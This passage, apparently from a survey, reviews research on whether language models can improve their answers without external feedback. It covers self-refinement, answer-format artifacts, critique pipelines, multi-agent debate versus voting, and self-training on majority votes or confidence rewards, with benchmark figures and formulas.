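Revision can raise a model's overall accuracy while making many of its right answers wrong. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though it changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones, because it corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers, which were far more numerous. Zhang also tried five revision prompts on the same BoolQ answers from 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the prompts that pushed harder for a change lowered it more than the neutral one did.

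The damage would matter less if a system could predict which answers to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to do this from features of the first answer, such as its confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier chose raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier kept the first answers, which lost the entire gain. Zhang treats the classifier results as exploratory. Because the classifiers learned from gold labels, the combined system uses external feedback even though the revision step does not.

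### When the second answer is only easier to read

Llama-3.1-8B's starting score of 17.4% on grade-school maths is suspiciously low, since models a fifth of its size can score around 70%. The first prompt or the answer format may have lowered the score, and the second pass may have corrected that problem.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens. Suppose a length limit cuts off ten of a hundred first answers before the final number. The grading program marks all ten wrong. If six of them are complete and right after revision, accuracy rises by six points, even if the model never changed its mind about anything. The reverse happens when a long review uses up the space and the revised answer is the one that gets cut off. The total change therefore splits exactly into three parts:

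total change = change where both answers are readable + right answers that became readable − right answers that became unreadable

Chen, Qu and Wang tested models of 0.8 to 12 billion parameters on 29 model-task combinations. In the 12 where a meaningful share of answers was unreadable, the format effects were larger than the change in readable answers. Revision seemed to do harm when the prompts often led to cut-off revisions, but it seemed to help the same models on the same tasks after they repaired the prompts.

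They then took the reasoning the models had already written and forced the final answer into a readable format. Across 14 combinations, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the change in readable answers. They also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra. Accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points, but the change among readable answers was zero in all five combinations, though this test was small. Some of the recovered answers may also reflect further work on the problem, because a model that runs out of space may not have finished solving it. Only the smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed a readable answer, and the changes were frequently for the worse.

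Self-Refine reports an example of the same effect. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the worked examples with plain instructions, refinement raised ChatGPT's maths score from 22.1% to 59.0%. The model wrote its solutions as Python programs, and 71% of the first programs lacked a return statement. Refinement did not help when the first program was valid.

### Finding the fault and fixing it

If models fail mainly because they can't find their mistakes, they should do much better once someone tells them what is wrong. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. When models revised their own answers over five turns without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points on a score of about 31% and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the prompt listed the requirements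 an answer had missed, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. The researchers wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, so this feedback can give away part of the solution as well as show what is wrong, but the gap is still very large.

Small models have trouble correcting their mistakes even with hints they wrote after seeing the right answer. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters the right answer to each question they had got wrong, along with their own faulty reasoning. Each model wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then tried again with only the question and the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of 4.4 points across five tests of arithmetic and logic. The models retried only the questions they had missed, so accuracy could not fall, and some of the gain may be luck on a second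 attempt. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many of them were repetitive or went off topic.

This result does not show whether the models misunderstood their mistakes or failed to use good hints. Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, examined the stages separately by assigning models of different sizes to drafting, criticising and rewriting. On five tasks, including scheduling meetings and speeding up programs, the critic's size made little difference. With Qwen3 models, the share of programs successfully sped up varied by at most 4 percentage points with the critic's size and by 50 with the rewriter's. A rewriter that was too small could leave the answer worse than the draft.

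Even feedback from a 0.6-billion-parameter model added about 4 to 11 points compared with asking for a rewrite without any critique. In one example, it flagged that a schedule allowed 60 minutes for a meeting that needed 75. The 32-billion-parameter critic flagged that error too, and also that a second meeting fell outside the other person's free time. This kind of checking is much easier than finding a flaw in a proof, which may be why such a small critic could do it.

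### Critique or extra computation?

Rewriting an answer takes more computation than answering once, and extra computation can raise accuracy even without criticism. To account for this, Madaan and colleagues showed people a refined output next to four ordinary samples, and they still preferred the refined one. For questions with a definite answer, the fairer comparison is with a vote among sampled answers that uses the same amount of computation.

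Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, made that comparison with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. The token count included critiques and rewrites. In all six combinations of model and test, three rounds of Self-Refine scored lower than a vote that used as many tokens. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine scored 88.7% on GSM8K against 92.3% for the vote, and 66.7% on MATH-500 against 73.0%.

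In five of the six combinations, Self-Refine had the same accuracy as a single greedy answer but used roughly five to six times as many tokens. In Reflexion, a related method, the model retries only if it labels its own answer wrong. The smallest model labelled all its answers correct, so it never retried.

Mirzaei also sampled eight answers per question and compared counting votes with asking the model to pick the best answer. Counting votes scored 5 to 17 points higher for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters the difference was two points or less, too small to distinguish from zero. The ability to judge answers may therefore improve with size, but these models are far smaller than the best current ones.

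Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Refining Over Resampling*. They sampled eight solutions, refined each one four times, and then took a vote. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% this way, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight unrefined solutions.

The refined version used the same number of samples but far more computation, because each refinement takes three calls to the model and each final solution needs 13 calls instead of one. Rewriting without the critique still gave 55.6%, so criticism accounted for only 2.4 of the 28.6 points gained. The starting score was also low. Mirzaei's instruction-tuned version of the same model reached 55.8% on a sample of the same test with a plain vote over 16 solutions.

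### Verify-and-rewrite pipelines for olympiad problems

The strongest evidence for criticism comes from proofs, where there is often no short answer to vote on. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a system for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students with six very hard problems. The same model plays every part:

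1. It writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of reaching an answer.
2. It reviews and improves that solution.
3. Acting as a verifier, it checks every step and writes a report that separates critical errors from gaps in justification.
4. Optionally, it reviews the report and removes mistaken complaints.
5. It corrects the solution and returns to the third step.

The system accepts a solution only after it passes verification five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, without code or web search, it solved five of the six problems from 2025. In an outside evaluation where each model wrote 32 solutions and picked its best, the same models had scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively.

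The comparison does not isolate the effect of criticism. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always ran out on the first draft. Huang and Yang describe the second step as a way of giving it another budget of reasoning tokens. They did not match total computation across the methods they compared, or measure how often the verifier was right.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 out of 42 at IMO 2026, where the cutoff for gold was 29. The system used three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and no outside tools. It began with 384 proofs per problem. Two of the versions each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements gave full marks. If no proof was accepted, the system sent up to 16 of the best back with their critiques and generated 192 rewrites.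 It repeated this for at most eight rounds.

On 30 practice problems, the standard version of the model also worked alone, writing, judging and rewriting its own proofs. It had an accepted proof for 5 problems after the first round and 23 after the eighth. Some of that rise comes from the selection of problems, because Moshkov and colleagues chose them partly by how many rounds an earlier run of the same model had needed.

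For a version of the model with extra reinforcement learning, a second round of 128 rewrites raised the score of its accepted proofs from 47 to 82 out of 210. In a separate test, 128 additional fresh attempts raised the score only from 87 to 92. The two tests used different rules for accepting a proof, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that, on hard proofs, working on a promising attempt helps more than making another independent one.

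These pipelines also avoid the main danger in the keep-and-fix identity, which is that a bad rewrite replaces a good answer, as can happen in ordinary self-refinement. The earlier proofs stay in the pool, so a bad rewrite only wastes time, and the verifier can be extremely strict. In an audit of 300 proofs, the 16-judgement rule rejected 81.3% of the correct ones and accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect ones. The standard version, which judges each proof eight times on its own, accepted 31.6% of the incorrect ones.

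Two of the three versions had been trained for this work, partly on proofs and critiques written by another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That is external feedback, although it came before the contest. SCoRe, a method from 2024, also uses external feedback during training, applying reinforcement learning with gold labels to teach a model to correct its first answer. *Critique-RL* (2025) similarly trained a critic, and reached 75.9% on GSM8K with a three-billion-parameter model, compared with 72.7% for prompted Self-Refine. These results show that models can learn from feedback to correct themselves, but not that they can already do so when asked.

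Even sixteen unanimous judgements can share an error. On the practice problems, the Nemotron system accepted a proof that rested on a false symmetry argument, and a counterexample refutes its conclusion. All three versions had given it full marks eight times out of eight. At the IMO, the system's judges and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated its solutions to Problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave each solution one point out of seven.

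## Does debate between copies of a model add anything to voting?

In a debate, several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's solutions and revise their own. This combines voting, which ignores the reasoning behind each answer, with self-refinement, in which a model works only from its own drafts.

Researchers also use "debate" for a different arrangement, in which two advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and Khan and colleagues tested it on language models in 2024. The judge is a person or another model, so its verdict is external feedback, which copies don't get when they only read and revise.

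### How the copies revise

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, usually ran three copies of ChatGPT, which they called agents:

1. Each agent answers the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the others' full responses, with a request to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The agents repeat the second step, usually once.

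By the end the agents almost always agree. If they don't, later studies take the most frequent answer.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed the number of rubies and got a total of 225 gems. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, and correctly answered 595. After reading this, the first agent accepted the 140 rubies but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560, then switched to 595 in the next round.

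On grade-school maths problems, a single answer scored 77%, a vote among three answers 81% and debate 85%. On sums with six two-digit numbers, the scores were 67.0%, 69.0% and 81.8%. Du and colleagues also found questions on which every agent started out wrong but the debate ended with the right answer.

### Voting with the same number of answers

The vote in those experiments used three responses per question, while the debate used nine. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* repeated the test with the same prompts and GPT-3.5, on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions instead of 100, and gave both methods the same number of responses:

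| Responses per question | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | not yet begun |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Even this comparison favours debate slightly, because its later prompts contain the earlier solutions and so take more computation to read.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gave voting a harder test by counting only the five opening answers of each debate, while the debate itself used at least ten more responses. Across seven benchmarks, voting averaged 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 73.8% and 69.9% for the best form of debate.

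Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six tests, both methods averaged about 73%. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate changed the score by at most one point on each of four tests.

The original advantage of debate may have come partly from how the software extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues extracted Qwen's GSM8K answers with the earlier method, debate beat voting by 75.3% to 67.0%. When they told the agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%. As with self-refinement, some of the apparent gain from a second attempt probably came from answers being easier for the software to read.

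### Why revision might change nothing on average

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model an agent's belief as a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The chance that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After each round, the agent adds one count for every response it has seen, including its own.

Let A be an agent's total count, p the share belonging to the right answer, and n the number of responses it sees. If the agents it sees have the same average belief p, it expects to see n × p right answers. Its expected new belief is therefore:

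(A × p + n × p) / (A + n) = p

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Revision can raise or lower the belief on any one question, but the changes average to zero.

Suppose three identical agents each start with three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. All three see all the answers, which adds three counts and brings each agent's total to eight:

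| Right opening answers | Chance | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 0.5 |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 0.75 |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 0.6. A vote on the opening answers is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% after the agents revise once. Accuracy falls slightly because the agents have all seen the same answers, so they tend to be right or wrong together. The debate used six responses, and a vote over six independent answers, with ties broken at random, would be right 68.3% of the time.

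### What the counting model leaves out

The result depends heavily on the assumption that agents count answers and ignore the reasoning behind them. The model also assumes a fixed list of possible answers and gives every response equal weight. The condition on average beliefs holds when identical agents all see one another's answers, but it can fail when they are arranged in a chain or ring and see only their neighbours' answers. Debate is then no longer guaranteed to be neutral, although nothing in such a layout favours the right answer.

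When the agents differ, their individual beliefs can drift. Their pooled belief still doesn't drift on average if they all see one another and have equal total counts. Giving Qwen agents roles such as doctor and psychologist raised debate's accuracy on medical questions to 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote. But a similar team that included a lawyer and an economist scored 80.3% on GSM8K, far below the vote's 93.7%.

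Under the theoretical model, an agent that rereads only its own answer should neither gain nor lose accuracy on average, yet GPT-3.5 became less accurate when it reviewed its own answers. Choi and colleagues describe the agents' average accuracy as flat across rounds, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. On arithmetic, the agents averaged 54% in the first recorded round, while single answers from the same model scored 81%. Much of the loss in accuracy may therefore have come from the first exchange.

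Other theories of debate reach different conclusions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with work by Hu and colleagues (2025), who model debate as inference about a hidden concept and prove that it beats voting under certain conditions. In the coherence theory, debate is modeled as Gibbs sampling, a procedure that redraws each answer given the others.

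Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, keep the counting model but let each agent add extra counts after judging the arguments. The expected change in belief is then:

change in p = δ / new total count

Here δ is the expected number of extra counts the agent gives the right answer, minus the number it would give if it followed its current belief. In the three-agent example, suppose each agent adds one extra count, which goes to the right answer 80% of the time instead of 60%. Then δ is 0.2, the new total is nine, and the belief rises from 0.6 to about 0.622. If the agents are easily misled, δ is negative and debate makes them worse.

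Even a steady advantage produces smaller gains each round because the total count keeps growing. The agents' answers also become more alike, so the final vote corrects fewer errors. Liu and colleagues use these two effects to explain why debate often helps in the first rounds, then stops helping or does harm.

They also found that ordinary reinforcement learning on maths problems gave models little of this judgement. Across three Qwen models, one round of debate changed accuracy by between −0.6 and +0.8 points compared with a vote on the opening answers. After they trained the models to resolve pairs of conflicting solutions, debate improved accuracy by 1.7 to 4.9 points. This training used gold labels, though. The best debate average, 61.6%, was also below the 65.0% that the same model reached by voting over up to 32 answers.

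*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had agents state their confidence from 0 to 10. If confident answers are right more often, and agents give them more weight, the expected belief in the right answer rises. Here too, training models to do both required gold labels.

A second change needed no training. Zhu and colleagues sampled ten responses and started the debate with five that included as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the chance that at least one opening answer was right from 79% to 91%. Debate then beat a plain vote on most tests, by up to 4.5 points, but with both models it lost by about two points on the full MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. It also used several times as many responses as the vote.

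### Outvoted right answers

Debate can beat a vote by rescuing a right answer that only a minority of agents gave. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, split its effect into three parts:

gain over the vote = outvoted right answers recovered + right answers newly found − right votes lost

Suppose voting gets 70 of 100 questions right, and on another 15 the right answer is present but outvoted. If debate recovers six of those 15, finds one right answer that no agent had given, and changes three of the vote's right answers to wrong ones, accuracy rises four points to 74%.

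One experiment compared debates between four agents with a vote over 20 samples, using a reportedly matched computation budget. Debate raised the average score over eight tests from 71.6% to 74.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 58.2% to 60.1% for OLMo-3-7B. Most of Qwen's gain came from one test of 60 questions on morality, where its score rose from 30% to 50%. Its average gain over the other seven tests was 0.8 points.

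The GPQA science questions are better evidence for debate, because both models gained more than three points. On MATH-500, debate lowered Qwen's score by 0.7 points and OLMo's by 3.0. In four groups of OLMo agents, at least one agent began with the right answer but was outvoted on 3% to 6% of the MATH-500 questions. Debate could have corrected these errors, yet final accuracy was still lower than in the opening vote.

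Zhao and colleagues also tested whether agents respond to reasoning or only count answers. They showed an agent right and wrong solutions of equal length, with the stated answers removed. The right reasoning left the agent more favourable to the right answer in all four combinations of model and test. This contradicts the pure counting model, but it doesn't show that the agents can tell good reasoning from bad, because an agent that followed any argument to its conclusion would produce the same result.

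When copies of a model make the same error, they can outvote a correct answer. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on debate logs to decide when to overrule the majority, and they report a precision of 81.2% for its reversals. Training such a classifier requires gold labels.

### Training on the consensus

The agreement reached in a debate can also serve as training data. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. Three copies of a model answer a question and revise their answers once. The method takes the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label, separates the responses that match it from those that don't, and trains the model to make the matching responses more probable.

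The experiments tested several kinds of training on four models of two to eight billion parameters. Direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of one response relative to another, was among the most effective. With it, Llama-8B's accuracy on MATH rose from 22.9% to 46.0% for single answers and from 32.8% to 59.7% for debate.

The low starting scores partly reflect a limit of 256 tokens per response, which the trained models handled better. Samanta and colleagues report that the models still improve without the limit, but some of the other gains seem to come from fixing the format of the answers. The two-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.5% to 16.8% on GPQA, still below the 25% or so that guessing would score.

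To find out whether the debate itself mattered, they also trained the models on a plain majority vote over the opening answers. The table shows the change in single-answer accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model and test | Plain vote, GRPO | Plain vote, preferences | Debate, preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2B, MATH | +18.0 | +2.3 | +16.7 |
| Llama-3B, MATH | +5.3 | +3.4 | +12.5 |
| Phi-4B, MATH | +6.1 | +0.1 | +6.9 |
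| Llama-8B, MATH | +7.5 | +3.7 | +17.1 |
| Qwen-2B, GSM8K | +24.5 | +15.9 | +23.8 |
| Llama-3B, GSM8K | −22.3 | +1.6 | +3.7 |
| Phi-4B, GSM8K | +4.8 | +5.9 | +7.3 |
| Llama-8B, GSM8K | −13.5 | +12.9 | +18.2 |

Training on debate did best in six of the eight cases. The closest comparison is between the two columns for preference training, where debate scored higher every time, by 1.4 to 14.4 points. But the debate version also included the other agents' solutions in the training prompts, so the two versions differed in more than their pseudo-labels. In a separate GSM8K experiment with the three larger models, including those solutions raised the accuracy of the agents' initial answers by 0.9 to 1.9 points. An effect of that size could explain all of Phi-4B's advantage on GSM8K, but less than half of Llama-8B's.

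## How does a model train on its own agreed answers?

Debate is an elaborate way to produce a pseudo-label, and the first successful experiments with large models did without it. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on the solutions that won its own majority votes. A vote needs many samples for every new question. Training pays that cost once and changes the weights, so that a single answer becomes more accurate afterwards. The method has four steps:

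1. Sample 32 solutions to each training question.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Keep every solution that ends in that answer and discard the rest.
4. Fine-tune the model to make the kept solutions more probable.

The fourth step minimises this loss:

loss = −Σ log P(solution | question), summed over the kept solutions

In one example, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, and tips 20%. Two of three sampled solutions reach a total of $108. The third tips only on the entrees and reaches $96, so the vote removes it.

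Wrong majority answers enter the training data in the same way as right ones, but they do less harm because fewer solutions usually agree on them. A question on which 30 solutions agree adds 30 training solutions, while one on which 8 agree adds 8.

Training raised the accuracy of PaLM's single answers on GSM8K from 56.5% to 73.5%, close to the 74.4% that the original model reached by voting. With voting, the trained model reached 82.1%. Training on the final answers alone raised single-answer accuracy only to 61.6%, so the reasoning in the solutions mattered a great deal. Huang and colleagues also trained one model on questions from six datasets and tested it on other datasets. Its accuracy improved on all of the other datasets, including a set of algebra problems (35.8% to 39.0%).

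### Preferring frequent answers to rare ones

Fine-tuning on the winning solutions never shows the model what to avoid. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, pair a solution that reached the most frequent answer with one that reached the least frequent. Let V(y) be the number of votes for the answer in solution y, and k the number of samples. Each pair gets a weight:

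w = (V(y⁺) − V(y⁻)) / k

Here y⁺ is the preferred solution and y⁻ the rejected one. If eight samples split five, two and one, the weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A split of seven to one gives 0.75, so clearer votes have more influence. The loss is:

loss = −w log σ(β [log M(y⁺)/M₀(y⁺) − log M(y⁻)/M₀(y⁻)]) − (αw / length of y⁺) log M(y⁺)

M is the model in training, M₀ is the same model at the start of the round, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constants α and β set the strength of the two terms. The first term falls when the preferred solution gains probability relative to the rejected one. That could happen even if both became less probable, so the second term directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred solution.

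Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds on the base version of Llama-3 8B and compared single answers:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 14.5% |
| Fine-tuning on majority solutions | 56.7% | 17.0% |
| Preferences from votes | 63.9% | 19.7% |
| Preferences from gold labels | 64.3% | 20.3% |

Votes did nearly as well as gold labels here. However, Prasad and colleagues used held-out questions with gold answers to choose the agreement threshold and which version of the model to keep, which is a small amount of external feedback. After one round on MATH, accuracy was 17.4% when the winning answer needed half the votes and 14.8% when it needed 70%, a threshold that left fewer than 700 pairs to train on.

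The second round of training improved accuracy only for single answers. On GSM8K, a vote over eight samples scored 51.8% before training, 71.5% after one round and 71.1% after two.

### A model as its own judge

Open-ended requests have no final answer to count, so *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the vote with the model's own scores. Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each request, then scored each response three times, out of five, for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The average score was the reward. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a preference pair, and after training on these pairs, the model repeated the process.

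With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% before the self-scored rounds to 20.4% after two of them. Its responses more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced GPT-4's judgements. Llama also became slightly better at judging responses, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%.

This method relies on more external feedback than its name suggests. Yuan and colleagues first trained the model on 3,200 examples that people had written and 1,630 example evaluations that matched human rankings, and they used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training. The method also did not help with mathematics, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the self-scored rounds. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes this weakness as general to such methods. The weakness fits the earlier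 finding that models judge their own calculations poorly.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

The best-known method of this kind uses the vote as a reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the questions of the very test it will take, without the answers. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) repeats five steps:

1. Sample 64 answers to a question.
2. Take the most frequent final answer as the pseudo-label.
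3. Give each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Choose 32 of the answers and compute their GRPO advantages.
5. Update the weights, and use the updated model for the next samples.

Because of the last step, the pseudo-labels change as the model does, whereas PaLM's labels all came from the model before training.

In a smaller group of eight answers, all used for both the vote and the training, five are 34, two are 36 and one is 40. The pseudo-label is 34, so each answer of 34 gets a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375) = 0.484. Each answer of 34 therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77, and each of the other three has (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29.

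The update then adjusts every token in every answer. If c is the token's new probability divided by its old one and A is the advantage of its answer, GRPO maximises the average of:

min(c × A, clip(c, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function holds c between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, once the probability of a token in one of the responses with the answer 34 has risen by 20%, raising it further adds nothing to the objective. This keeps a single update from moving the model too far.

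If 34 is correct, a gold label would have produced the same update, but if 36 is correct, training makes the right answer less likely. As the model comes to favour 34, the group may split seven to one, which gives an advantage of +0.38 to each 34 and −2.65 to the other answer. Once all eight answers agree, the advantages are zero and the question provides no further training signal.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) gives less common answers partial credit. It groups responses by meaning and rewards each response with its group's share of the samples. In the example, 34 would earn 0.625, 36 would earn 0.25 and 40 would earn 0.125. The advantages would be +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68, so training would lower the probability of 36 less than that of 40. The method skips questions on which the responses already agree. It also skips those on which the responses are very scattered,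 because their consensus is unreliable.

TTRL's most quoted result is a rise from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a test of 30 problems. That was for a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, and the gains in other families were mostly smaller:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% → 23.3% | 34.8% → 56.6% | 60.5% → 80.5% |
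| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7% → 69.2% | 81.6% → 88.9% | 89.6% → 90.9% |

After training on its own agreed answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well on MATH-500 as it did after training on gold labels for the same questions. The self-trained model's single answers also beat a vote over 64 answers from the original model, which is puzzling because that vote was the initial source of the labels.

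Some of the largest gains probably came from improvements in how the model wrote its answers. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five difficulty levels of MATH-500. Before training, the model solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 32.5% of those at level four, so something other than difficulty was probably lowering its score on the easiest ones. Its responses to those problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy rose to 71.2% on the easiest level and 58.7% on level four.

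Later methods mostly change which votes count. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), for example, rewards the majority answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. Co-Reward also takes a vote on a rephrased version of the question, which can reveal when an answer depends on the original wording.

### Rewards from confidence

The model's own token probabilities can provide a reward for any text, and He et al. collect the formulas researchers have tried. In the table, pₜ(v) is the probability of token v at position t, yₜ is the token the model wrote at that position, T is the number of tokens in the response, and U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

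| Reward | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | Ruling out unlikely tokens very firmly |
| Negative entropy | (1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v) | Little doubt about each next token |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) | Predictable wording |
| Sequence probability | Πₜ pₜ(yₜ) | Predictable and short responses |
| Probability gap | Highest minus second-highest probability, averaged over the final answer's tokens | A clear favourite for the answer |

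Self-certainty and negative entropy both rise as the model becomes more confident, but negative entropy cannot exceed zero, while self-certainty has no upper limit. With only two possible tokens, at probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, self-certainty is 1.61 and entropy is 0.056. At 0.999 and 0.001, self-certainty rises to 2.76 and entropy falls to 0.008. A model rewarded for self-certainty can always increase its reward by making an unlikely token even less likely.

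Sequence probability strongly favours short responses because each extra token multiplies it by a number below one. If every token has probability 0.9, a 50-token response is about 190 times as probable as a 100-token one. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the logarithm of sequence probability as its reward, so despite the title, the model in that analysis never writes a judgement of its own response.

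Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses self-certainty as the reward in GRPO. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 competition problems with three different rewards, then tested it on mathematics, on writing programs (LiveCodeBench) and on predicting what programs output (CRUXEval):

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
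|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Gold label | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Self-certainty did slightly worse on mathematics and clearly better on code, although none of the training problems involved code. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because self-certainty rewards the whole response and not only its final answer. Models trained this way often wrote out their reasoning before the code, even when the prompt asked for a different format.

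The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but before training, it answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. Training on its own confidence probably taught it to respond in a usable form rather than to do grade-school mathematics.

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, checked for this effect. Their method, RENT, uses negative entropy as the reward. As a comparison, they also trained each model with a reward for nothing except putting the answer in the right format. Averaged over five tests of mathematics and science, the results for four instruction-tuned models were:

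| Model | No training | Format reward | Entropy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 53.1% | 57.7% | 60.1% |

Learning the format could account for between a third and two-thirds of each gain. The remainder of each gain appeared in all three model families, but on four of the five tests the models trained on the test questions. On GSM8K, which had separate training questions, the entropy reward beat the format reward by more than a point only for Mistral.

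Prabhudesai and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B random rewards, and its average still rose to 52.8%, the same as with the format reward. A gain in a Qwen model is therefore weak evidence that a particular reward works, unless the experiment includes a control like this. The same model reached 55.9% with majority voting and 55.5% with self-certainty. RENT's lead over voting came entirely from the 30 AIME problems.

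The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 83.4% on MATH-500 before RENT, the same score the base version reached after TTRL. The two studies sampled answers differently, but the match suggests that TTRL may mostly have brought out abilities that ordinary instruction tuning also brings out.

*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that making a model more confident by reducing its entropy brings meaningful improvements within ten training steps. It also finds that reducing entropy further can harm reasoning, an early sign of collapse.

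### Questions the model writes itself

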